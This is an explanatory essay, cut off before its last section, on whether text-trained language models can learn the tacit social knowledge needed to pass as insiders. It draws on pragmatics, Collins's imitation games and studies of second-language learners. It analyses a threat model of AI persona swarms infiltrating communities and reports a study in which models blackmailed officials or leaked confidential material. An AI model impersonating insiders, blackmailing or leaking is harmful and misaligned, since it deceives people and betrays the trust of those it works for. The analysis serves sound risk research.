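# Can text-trained AI systems acquire the tacit social competence needed to pass as insiders?

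## The question and the steps it breaks into

A language model is an AI system trained mainly to predict text and then tuned to converse. Language models write fluently in many languages, and people often take them for human in short typed conversations. Belonging to a human group requires more than fluency. The members of a family, a hospital ward or an online forum know how to tease each other, when to keep quiet and what needs no explaining, and they have mostly never written this down. An insider is someone a group's members treat as one of their own. A person or machine passes when others take it for a member of a category it does not belong to. If a model could learn a group's tacit knowledge from text, it might pass as an insider, and the members might then trust it with information, money or votes.

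In an invented but ordinary exchange, eight friends are planning a weekend away in a group chat. One asks who needs a lift on Saturday and says Dan has offered to drive. Marek replies that he will get the train. Two people post laughing faces, Dan posts a picture of a petrol can, and the talk moves on to food. A stranger reading the chat would probably think Marek just prefers the train. The friends recognise an affectionate joke about last spring, when Dan ran out of fuel on the motorway with four of them in the car. They also know things that none of them would think to say, such as that Marek can tease Dan this way but Dan's new partner probably can't yet, that the joke is good for one more round at most, and that answering Marek with a list of departure times would miss the point.

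Linguists call this skill pragmatic competence, the ability to convey and understand intended meaning in ways that suit the people and the situation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language model capabilities, uses the term to cover indirect requests, figurative language, politeness and sociocultural meaning, and separates it from understanding the literal meaning of words and sentences.

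Marek's line about the train carries an implicature, a term the philosopher H. P. Grice coined for something a speaker conveys without saying it outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a plainer example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says that she has to work. She has told him no, although her sentence does not mean that. Alan infers it from her words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and some background knowledge, such as that going to the party is not work. Had he asked what she was doing today, the same words would have conveyed something else. Nearly every adult has the background knowledge Alan uses, but Marek's friends need to know the story of the petrol to understand his line.

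That story belongs to their common ground, which is what the people in a conversation know that they all know. It is not enough for each friend to remember the breakdown privately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow. In the other, she sends a single email to both. Both men learn this either way, but only the joint email makes it common ground.

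Spelled out in full, the idea never ends: each person knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on. Herbert Clark (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, counts the statements needed for just the first four levels. For n people the total is n + n² + n³ + n⁴, which comes to 30 for two people, 340 for four and more than 11,000 for ten, and nobody keeps such a list in their head. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative, in which people rely on a shared basis, an event that shows each of them both the fact and that the others have seen it too. Every message in a group chat supplies such a basis, because it appears in front of everyone. A model that reads the chat has those bases but not the motorway.

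The friends could not easily explain some of what they know, even if somebody asked. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. We recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description we gave would fit millions of other people. Medical students who have learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook still have to learn at the bedside how to recognise it, and a teacher's instructions always leave something that the pupil has to work out alone. Tacit knowledge here has a slightly wider meaning, covering knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. The difference between "do not" and "cannot" matters a good deal for a machine that learns from text. Dan's friends could tell the petrol story tomorrow but have no reason to, whereas none of them could write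 down the rule for when a joke has gone stale.

### How a language model comes by what it knows

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The text includes arguments, jokes and quarrels between all sorts of people, and the model gets better at continuing all of them. Developers then tune the model, first on examples of instructions with good answers, then towards the answers that human raters, or another model standing in for them, prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a single character, the Assistant,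 which tuning draws out and refines from the many characters the model learned to simulate. The parameters normally stay fixed when people use the model. It works from the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or stored notes that someone has added. A few examples in the context can change how the model behaves without further training.

A model can therefore know something about Dan's friends from its training, which may have included the talk of thousands of similar groups, and from its context, which may include this group's own messages. Tuning has also trained it to act like someone who looks up departure times.

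### Three achievements and two ways in

People use "passing" to mean several things, some much harder than others. To pass as human among strangers, a model only needs to avoid giving itself away. The participants share no past, and the conversation usually lasts only minutes. Most of the Turing-style experiments test this kind of passing.

To pass as a nurse, a physicist or a local, a model needs the knowledge that members of that group assume they share. Clark calls this communal common ground. Doctors assume that other doctors know "myocardial" and "infarction", and San Franciscans assume that other San Franciscans know Noe Valley and Crissy Field. Members share this knowledge with many people they will never meet, so a lot of it is in print.

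Being accepted by a particular group over time draws on what Clark calls personal common ground, which comes from events the members went through together. No training corpus contains those events unless the members wrote about them publicly. Acceptance also has to survive repeated contact, because a slip that a stranger would forgive or forget is something the group talks about by the fifth time it happens.

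Clark thinks chatbots are narrowly limited in both respects. They have no mothers, hometowns or degrees, and the only community they share with an English speaker is other English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether there is any point in bringing up leptons. This fairly describes how people treat a machine they know is a machine. But if a chatbot's replies conceal what it is, they can also include a false hometown and doctorate. The other people in the conversation then have to discover that the biography is false, and the physicist has no reason to wonder about bringing up leptons until one of the replies gives a reason.

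Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Many people could convince a tourist that they are local, but the neighbours would find them out within a day. Acceptance does not require passing, since a group may grow fond of a bot that everyone knows is a bot.

How the impostor enters the group also matters. In *The Stranger*, a classic sociology essay, Schuetz (1944) studied the person who tries to be accepted, or at least tolerated, by an existing group, such as an immigrant, an applicant to a closed club, a fiancé meeting the family, or an army recruit. Members rely on what Schuetz calls recipes, ready-made ways of acting and interpreting what others do, which they never think to question. The stranger has to question nearly all of them, and appears to the group as "a man without a history".

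That handicap also helps an impostor who joins as a newcomer, because nobody expects a newcomer to know about the petrol. A newcomer can ask why everyone is laughing, get some jokes wrong, and improve. Someone who impersonates Marek starts with everything Marek has earned, including the right to tease Dan, but asking the same questions could expose them immediately, and seven people can compare each message with years of memories. The newcomer needs general competence and a lot of time, while the impersonator needs specific knowledge but may need it for only ten minutes.

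### The worry as five claims

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes the worry in its strongest form. One operator could run coordinated AI personas, perhaps thousands of them, that have lasting identities and memories, settle into communities for long periods, and slowly shift what people there talk about. Five things have to be true for a text-trained persona to do this as an insider with little human help.

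1. Text records a group's unwritten social rules.
2. A model trained on that text learns the rules.
3. The model can apply them live, in a conversation that keeps moving.
4. The group's checks do not reach what the model lacks.
5. Acceptance leads to cooperation.

Text can record unwritten rules because people who follow a rule leave traces of it. A million forum threads show who teases whom and what happens after a joke falls flat, even if nobody states a principle. Silences and matters settled with a look leave fainter traces. The record is also uneven across dialects and languages. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the automatic filters developers use to strip hate speech from training data can also remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) similarly argues that a model may produce grammatical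 text in an African language and still be unable to persuade anyone in a specific political and cultural setting, so the question is which communities and registers its training data represent.

Even with a good record, a model may not learn what members know. Training rewards prediction across all the text at once, so a model could learn the average manner of ten thousand forums and miss that regulars on one of them find exclamation marks rude.

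Using the rules in live interaction is another separate ability. Schuetz compared the newcomer to a spectator who jumps from the stalls onto the stage. The newcomer's picture of the group was used only by people who watched from outside, so the group's members have never had the chance to correct it by reacting to it. A freshly pretrained model is in much the same position, because it learned from conversations in which nobody was answering it. Tuning supplies reactions, but they come from raters rather than the group.

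There is some direct evidence that models can describe the right social behavior without following it. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) with OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model several generations behind those of late 2026. GPT-4 played a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. When asked, it could state the sensible solution, which is to take turns, but it did not take turns when playing. Newer models may well do better, and a concert game is very different from a group chat, so the result is mainly a reason not to infer live skill from good answers to questions about it.

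Every impostor lacks something that insiders have, and passing depends on whether the group checks for it. Having no body doesn't put a model at a disadvantage in a group that communicates only by typing. Some groups ask newcomers for a voice call, a document, or a current member to vouch for them, while others ask for nothing, so the same model could go undetected in one forum and be exposed within a day in another.

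Acceptance does not guarantee cooperation. People are friendly with many forum regulars to whom they would never lend money. Cooperation here means that members do something for the supposed insider that they would not do for a stranger, such as share a confidence, send a payment, change a vote, or vouch for it to another group.

The full worry depends on all five claims, and none can substitute for another. A model with perfect manners gets nowhere if the first phone call exposes it, and an undetected one does limited damage if nobody will do anything for it. All five claims are also less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. Those numbers are only an illustration, and the real ones surely differ from group to group.

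Weaker versions of the worry require less of the model, and some are more immediate. A fraud that depends on one short conversation with a stranger doesn't require knowing any particular group's rules. An operator who wants to understand a community before sending a human into it needs the model to have learned the rules, but not to use them live. A persona that only reads messages in a private group does its harm without any cooperation beyond being let in. A human partner can also supply whatever the model is missing. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests that such human-AI hybrids may be the more immediate risk. As of October 2026, it described fully autonomous swarms as mainly experimental and not widely documented in real influence campaigns, though the technical and economic barriers to using them were falling fast.

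### Who would want it

Fraudsters have the most obvious motive. They use social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing or revealing something, and impersonation suits them because the victim already trusts whoever they are impersonating. States want intelligence and influence, and can maintain a persona for years before using it. A company might want fake satisfied customers or fellow hobbyists to recommend its products, and these only need to pass as a kind of person, not as a particular individual. Undercover police have a harder task, because the groups they want to infiltrate are often the ones that check newcomers most carefully.

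The remaining candidate is an AI system with aims of its own. The evidence here is thin and indirect. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers worked with email access inside a fictional company. All were older than the leading models of late 2026. When the company's direction conflicted with their assigned goals, some of the models blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material. This showed a willingness to act against people under staged pressure, but it involved no attempt to pass as anyone. An AI system that already works in an office may have little use for a disguise, because its colleagues know what it is and many of them cooperate with it every day.

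## Tacit knowledge and how much of it can be learned from talk alone

Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering along a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, falls with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. Polanyi concluded that explicit knowledge always depends on some tacit knowledge, because a person who has a rule must still know how to apply it. If he was right, no archive can hold everything that a group's members know. Whether a model trained on archives can pass as an insider then depends on how much the archives leave out and whether the group would notice the gap.

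### Why knowledge stays unspoken

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since 1972, thinks knowledge can be tacit for quite different reasons. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain but haven't; somatic tacit knowledge, which is in their bodies; and collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society and which people pick up by living in it.

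Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, take their example of relational knowledge from the early days of the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy that group and mount the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short enough for the laser to have a chance of working, though the builders did not need to know that. People only later explained the difference in terms of the wire's inductance and wrote it down.

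Text can convey relational knowledge, such as the story of Dan and the petrol, once somebody has written it down. But groups keep producing more of it, so the written record is always somewhat behind.

Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, which human readers can't get from text because their nerves and muscles have to learn it by practice. This limit comes from the human body, though, and engineers can program a machine to balance a bicycle from explicit equations. Somatic knowledge matters little in a typed chat and probably more on a phone call, where people notice a laugh that comes half a second late.

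Collective knowledge is the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to learn from talk alone. Cycling in traffic depends on it, since riders and drivers judge who will give way based on habits that differ between cities and change over the years. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a soldier can perform the same way every time, with a greeting, which has to fit the occasion. Somebody who greets everyone in exactly the same way will sooner or later seem to be joking, hostile or foreign. Text contains a vast number of greetings, together with what people said next, so a model can learn a good deal about which ones fit. Collins holds that people acquire collective knowledge only through immersion in the society that has it. Most of what makes someone an insider is collective knowledge, so the disagreement about language models is largely about whether text can substitute for immersion.

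### Fluency without practice

From the mid-1990s, Collins spent about ten years going to nearly every conference held by gravitational-wave physicists, who build very large instruments to detect tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build the apparatus, but by the late 1990s he found that he could talk physics with them over lunch pretty well. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a community's talk without the ability to do what its members do.

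Even specialists learn about much of their own project through talk. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions doesn't do the data analysis or most of the other jobs on the project, and understands those jobs by talking to the people who do them. A well-immersed outsider lacks only that physicist's practical skill in designing suspensions. Project managers and peer reviewers also make technical decisions about work they don't do themselves.

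In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose the strongest version of this idea, which they call the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that in any test using language alone, someone who had fully mastered a community's talk would be indistinguishable from someone who also did the work. Collins illustrates it with a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth but, after talking at great length with tennis players, understands tennis as well as they do. He and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and say they did not really believe it when they started testing it on blind people in 2007.

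The idea came out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a machine could not be intelligent without a body. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, yet spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

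Two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, later objected that Madeleine had plenty of bodily experience. People fed her, washed her and carried her about, and she could feel loved or hungry. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept this for the sake of argument but reply that her understanding of other people's lives must still have come from conversation. That seems right, but she is a less useful precedent for a language model because she grew up among people who talked to her about things happening around them. Her case cannot settle how much a learner could get from language without such a childhood.

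Interactional expertise weakens the most obvious objection, that a system which has never worked a night shift can't talk like a nurse who has. But Collins and Evans do not think reading is enough to acquire it. By immersion in a language they mean long and repeated conversation with the people who do the work, and conversation has tacit skills of its own. Someone who reads the professional journals without mixing with the professionals has only what Collins calls "primary source knowledge". He ranks this lower because such a reader cannot tell which published papers the specialists ignore. Collins and Evans also suspect that fluency would fade or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners. On their account, a model that had read everything but talked to nobody would still be an outsider.

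### A sociologist passes as a physicist

Collins tested his own fluency with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Alan Turing based his test for machines on the same parlour game. In Collins's version, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked him as the physicist. Jim Giles reported the result in *Nature*, and *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency's summary, reported Collins's conclusion that outsiders "can develop a kind of expertise in a scientific field."

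The rules helped Collins considerably. Collins and Evans acknowledge that judges could not ask mathematical questions, and that nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate and what the supervisor wore. Somebody also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008), a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objected that a single mathematical problem would have told the sociologist from the physicist. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who confirmed that mathematics was central to his work. A current language model needs the ban on mathematical questions less than Collins did, because it can do much of the mathematics. That ability would not help it with questions about a supervisor's clothes, which are part of what Clark calls personal common ground. A test that leaves out such questions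 measures technical conversation more than membership.

By 2015 Collins had moved away from the field and wanted to know how much he had lost. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a larger test with eight new questions. One asked how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Collins answered the questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers saw the answers in random order, without names, and scored each from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32.

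| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Score from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their own colleagues and six above the physicists from neighbouring fields, who did only slightly better than the social scientists. Years of conversation had taught him something that those physicists had not learned from a physics degree and the occasional seminar. The test was small, with nine people answering eight questions, but the gap is wide. The result is also some evidence against the Physics World reviewer's view that a physicist from another field would referee better than a fluent sociologist, though it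 is not decisive, since refereeing can involve checking the mathematics.

The last column is just as relevant to impostors. Social scientists with no background in the subject gave everybody roughly the same mark, and Collins concluded that the public is very easy to fool. A pretender who talks only to outsiders needs hardly any expertise.

### Why minorities make better pretenders

Collins and his colleagues then played the game with whole groups of people. They expected blind people to be better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. They were, and Collins gives the difference as 86 percent to 13 percent, though the number of participants was small.

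Games on colour-blindness and perfect pitch had begun in 2004. Collins gives no figures for these and doesn't say who did better. On his theory, the colour-blind should have done better because they grow up surrounded by talk about colour, and so should people with perfect pitch, because they spend their lives among people without it. Collins and Evans add that judges with ordinary colour vision did no better than chance at picking out colour-blind pretenders.

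Exposure is only part of the explanation, because the judge also has to think of a question that will catch a pretender. People with ordinary colour vision tend to believe that colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamp. Colour-blind people know that this is wrong and that others believe it, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and wait for the mistake. A judge with ordinary colour vision has no similar question to ask, because they have had little reason to wonder which parts of seeing in colour a colour-blind person would get wrong. Ribeiro and Lima argued from this that the game measures judges more than pretenders. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge's skill matters, but point out that the pretender still has to give a plausible answer.

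A group's size and its power can also have opposite effects on how well its members understand outsiders. Large-scale games in South Africa found that white people understood black people much better than the reverse, although other writers had argued that in the United States black people understood white people better. Collins thought changing power relations might have contributed to the South African result. White people are a small minority in South Africa, so the result may fit an explanation based on who meets whom, but it does not fit the idea that the less powerful always know the powerful better. *Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) reported that in early trials at Cardiff, straight students were much better at passing as gay than people who did not go to church were at passing as Christians. The straight students had probably talked more with gay friends than the others had with churchgoers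 about church.

A language model has read more of most groups' written talk than any human outsider could. If competence depends mainly on exposure, the model should do best with groups that write a lot in public about their own lives. It should do worse with groups that other people write about more than they write themselves, because the text it learned from would be full of mistakes like the one about traffic lights. The human games make this a reasonable guess, though they did not test it.

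### How well judges can tell

A simple count of correct guesses can be misleading, because some judges are generous and others suspicious. A judge who calls everyone genuine never wrongs a real member and never catches a pretender. To separate skill from generosity, researchers use sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". They start from the hit rate, which is the share of genuine members whom the judge accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of pretenders whom the judge accepts as genuine. Then they calculate

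d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. The z of 0.50 is 0, higher proportions give positive numbers and lower ones give negative numbers. Suppose a judge accepts 70 percent of the genuine members and 35 percent of the pretenders. The z of 0.70 is about 0.52 and the z of 0.35 is about −0.39, so d′ is about 0.91. A judge who accepted 90 percent of both groups would have a d′ of 0, despite the high acceptance rate. When half the people are pretenders, a judge with a d′ of 0.91 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting is right about two times in three.

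Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, used this measure to study blindness again. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing a road at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then assessed the 32 transcripts one at a time, deciding whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists with an average of 13 years' experience in the education and rehabilitation of blind people, and 136 sighted people who rarely had contact with anyone blind.

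The blind judges reached a d′ of 0.937 at detecting sighted people pretending to be blind, compared with 0.678 for the specialists and 0.441 for the other sighted judges. For judges with no bias, those figures would mean being right about 68, 63 and 59 percent of the time. The blind judges were clearly better than the ordinary sighted judges, but the specialists' lead over the ordinary sighted judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Arsal and colleagues present their results as evidence that people can acquire tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it. The specialists' scores are the natural test of that claim, and they support it only weakly. Because the specialists took part as judges, the study also does not show whether they could have passed as blind.

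In the reverse comparison, sighted judges scored 0.668 against blind people pretending to be sighted, higher than their score against sighted people pretending to be blind. Based on Collins's results, Arsal and colleagues had expected these judges to perform at chance. Blind judges scored 0.244 and could not reliably identify the pretenders.

Differences in method may account for some of this. Collins's judges made up their own questions and compared two people's answers, whereas these judges read one reply at a time to a fixed question. Length may also have exposed the sighted imitators, whose descriptions averaged 184 words, compared with 338 for those by blind people. One blind participant described lining up with a guide dog at the kerb and waving a hand forward to show drivers that the crossing had begun. A sighted participant pretending to be blind talked mostly about traffic noise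 and beeping signals, which a sighted person would think of first.

### What specialists say only to each other

Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people seemed to write and cite everything the journal published, and the paper looked to them like typical anti-relativity crankery. One added that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

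Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models cannot learn them the same way because they are not included in those groups. They concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from the statistics of the literature, where fringe papers are rare. But new ideas are also rare when they first appear, and physicists would not want a method that rejected both. Collins gives an example of how little such a judgement can show in print. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had lost his credibility by claiming to have found gravitational waves, published a paper linking the waves to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Yet in 2015 the paper passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

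In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) report two attempts to show that models lack this sort of knowledge. Both concerned instruments like those used by LIGO, the American project that first detected gravitational waves. One prompt asked whether such instruments could detect a symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most of the answers blandly described how the detectors work. Some included bizarre suggestions that ignored facts everyone on the project takes for granted, such as that an instrument several kilometres long can't be turned to face a different way.

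The other prompt contained a report that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and a request to write it up for a physics journal. The finding is impossible for two reasons. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and a system with such a massive black hole emits waves at too low a frequency for LIGO to detect. Only one or two of the models identified the first problem, and none identified the second. Collins and colleagues do not name the models when they describe these trials, so it is hard to say how far behind the models of late 2026 they were. The paper's main experiment, in November 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is now a year old.

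Neither failure on the LIGO write-up was probably due to a lack of private conversation, since the mass limit of neutron stars and the frequency range of LIGO are both in print. More likely, the models had learned the relevant facts but did not apply them, perhaps because the prompt asked them to write a paper and they wrote one. A physicist would have stopped at the first line. Failing to apply known facts is still a weakness in a would-be insider, but better training could fix it without access to physicists' private conversations.

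Collins and Thorne's own experiment raises the same doubt. It uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In late April 2025 the researchers gave 20 models a version in which the players were among the few survivors of an apocalypse. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek R1, all well over a year older than the leading models of late 2026. All 20 advised switching. The researchers also explained the original problem to some people and asked them the new question. Of the 14 who replied, the researchers excluded two who gave no reasons and two who got stuck on the original puzzle. The other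 ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

The contrast is striking even allowing for the discarded replies. But everybody knows that goats give milk and cars need petrol, and plenty of people have written it down. The models failed to pick up the new purpose of a familiar question. Friends often use familiar words for a new purpose, as Marek did with his remark about the train.

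### When the talk is already in writing

Many groups now do much of their talking in text, but Collins and Thorne don't think this removes the barrier they rely on. They count email and texting as a continuation of conversation only when the people involved already know each other from meeting face to face. Collins ran into this problem himself when LIGO made its first detection in September 2015. He was on the physicists' email lists and saved 104 messages from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier, he reckons, he would have known all but about five. He could read the messages but couldn't tell how seriously to take many of them. When he told one physicist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps not so weird considering who had made it.

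This works well for a project whose members see each other at conferences, but less well for a forum whose members have never met, because everyone's reputation there was made in writing. Someone who read five years of the forum's posts could see whose suggestions the others take up and whose they politely ignore. A model can read those posts too, if they are in its context or training data. The idea of interactional expertise doesn't rule out a model learning reputations this way, though it would still lack the private messages in which people often say what they really think of each other.

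The remaining problem is then access to the messages. Collins and Thorne are right that closed groups do not invite language models to join. But if a group relies on keeping its talk private, one careless member can expose that talk by pasting a conversation into a model or by having an account stolen along with its archive.

One question in Collins's second test asked what physicists gain by putting a detector underground. Collins had become fluent in the field through immersion, and he marked the specialists' answers wrong and his own right. After many inquiries, he found that he was ten years out of date. He had learned that the main problem was wind moving the air above the instrument, but the field had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. He blames his lack of contact with the physicists. But he also quotes a 2011 review article that gives the newer view,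 so he could have learned it by reading, and a model trained on the physics literature would probably have learned it too.

Computers have already mostly overcome the barrier of fluent speech. In 2016 Collins called this "a distant dream". Ten years later he and Thorne judge machines to be at or past the threshold, and can imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists to pick up their talk as he did. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before specialising. Collins lacked that apprenticeship too, and he says this limits his judgement about which papers to ignore. Yet the specialists scored him nearly level with their colleagues. An impostor can evidently pass, at least in a restricted test, without being able to do everything a member does.

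Collins and Thorne also expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, as happened with an earlier puzzle. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT recommended switching anyway, but a year or so later it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne think it could now copy the solution, because people had discussed the puzzle online or the developer had corrected the answer by hand, and that the model had not become cleverer. That may well explain the glass doors, but it explains less well what happened when Collins invented another version, in which the doors were solid but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

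Even if they are right about where the improvement comes from, that would do little to help a group detect an impostor. The members see only whether a reply fits, and a borrowed answer fits as well as an original one. They are protected by the delay between something happening in the group and text about it reaching a model. That delay may have ended years ago for a specialist's jargon, but for what happened at dinner last night it lasts until somebody mentions it in the chat.

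## How second-language learners acquire social competence and where it fails

Collins learned to talk physics as an adult, by mixing with physicists. Millions of people do something similar when they move abroad and have to live in a language they learned late, and a few of them pass as natives. Teachers drill these learners in grammar and pronunciation, but the learners also have to work out how blunt a refusal can be, and whether "we must have lunch" is an invitation. Linguists have studied them for more than forty years, which makes them the best-documented case of outsiders picking up a community's unwritten rules.

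### Two ways to get it wrong

Jenny Thomas's *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983) distinguishes two mistakes that even fluent learners make. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker chooses wording that hearers understand differently from how it was meant. Her best-known example is the Russian word for "of course", which can serve as a warm yes. If someone asks a Russian visitor in English whether a restaurant is good, and the visitor answers "of course", the English speaker may think the visitor is calling the question stupid.

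In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges what is appropriate in a situation. Suppose a first-time dinner guest asks the hosts, in perfectly polite English, how much they paid for their flat. The question may express ordinary friendly interest where the guest comes from. Better phrasing would not help, because the hosts object to the question itself.

Thomas thought pragmalinguistic failure fairly easy to fix, since a teacher can explain how English speakers use "of course" much as she would explain a verb ending. Sociopragmatic failure is harder to fix because it comes from beliefs about things like privacy and rank, and adults dislike having those corrected. Both mistakes do more damage when the speaker is fluent, because people make allowances for a halting speaker but tend to conclude that a fluent speaker who sounds rude is rude.

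Thomas (1984), in *Cross-cultural discourse as 'unequal encounter'*, used a related idea to explain why some non-native speakers seem domineering to English-speaking equals. To keep the conversation working, these speakers rely on devices that native speakers associate with talk between unequals. A learner who worries about being misunderstood, for example, might keep checking that the other person has followed, and so sound like a headteacher.

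### What a request weighs

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson tried to describe the judgement that sociopragmatic failure gets wrong. In *Politeness* (1987) they start from "face", which covers a person's wish for approval and wish to be left unimposed upon. A request threatens the second of these, and the speaker takes more trouble to soften it the more it weighs. They give the weight as

W = D + P + R

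where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it. Each gets a value on a short scale, say from 1 to 5.

Suppose Ana started a new job last month and wants to borrow a phone charger from the colleague at the next desk. They know each other a little (D = 2), he has no power over her (P = 1) and the favour is tiny (R = 1), so W is 4 and "Can I borrow your charger?" is polite enough. She also needs a reference by tomorrow from the head of department, whom she has met once. For this request, D, P and R are each about 4, so W is about 12. She will probably apologise, explain the deadline and make it easy to refuse, or she may decide not to ask.

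Thomas's two kinds of failure occur at different points in this calculation. Ana makes a pragmalinguistic mistake if she correctly rates her request for a reference at 12 but chooses words that English speakers would use for a 4. She makes a sociopragmatic mistake if she rates the request at 4, perhaps because managers in her last country routinely wrote references overnight.

However, two requests with the same total can need different wording. Asking a stranger in the street for the time scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and asking a close friend to lend you a car for a week scores 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. "Excuse me, I'm sorry to trouble you" suits the stranger but would alarm the friend. The total indicates roughly how much care to take, but the right words also depend on which of the three numbers is high.

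Lim, in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, found that the largest group of critics disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory applies to all cultures. Brown and Levinson claim only that people everywhere care about face and weigh social distance, power and the size of the imposition, and they allow the values of these three factors to differ between cultures. But politeness does more than soften requests. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, discusses it both as a strategy and as "social indexing", a way of marking who people are to each other. For example, a Japanese speaker has to choose an honorific for a superior even when asking for nothing.

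Other critics object to treating D and P as facts that the speaker looks up before talking. *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness* (Rudick and McGeough, 2019) reviews several such challenges and treats politeness as part of how people create identity and power. If Ana asks the head of department for the reference as she would ask an old friend, she is in effect proposing that they are on those terms, and the head can accept or reject the proposal in replying. Marek can tease Dan because they are close, and the teasing also helps keep them close.

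An outsider therefore has to estimate the three values in the formula. Members already know them, at least well enough to start talking, and notice when somebody is trying to change them.

### Five years without a lesson

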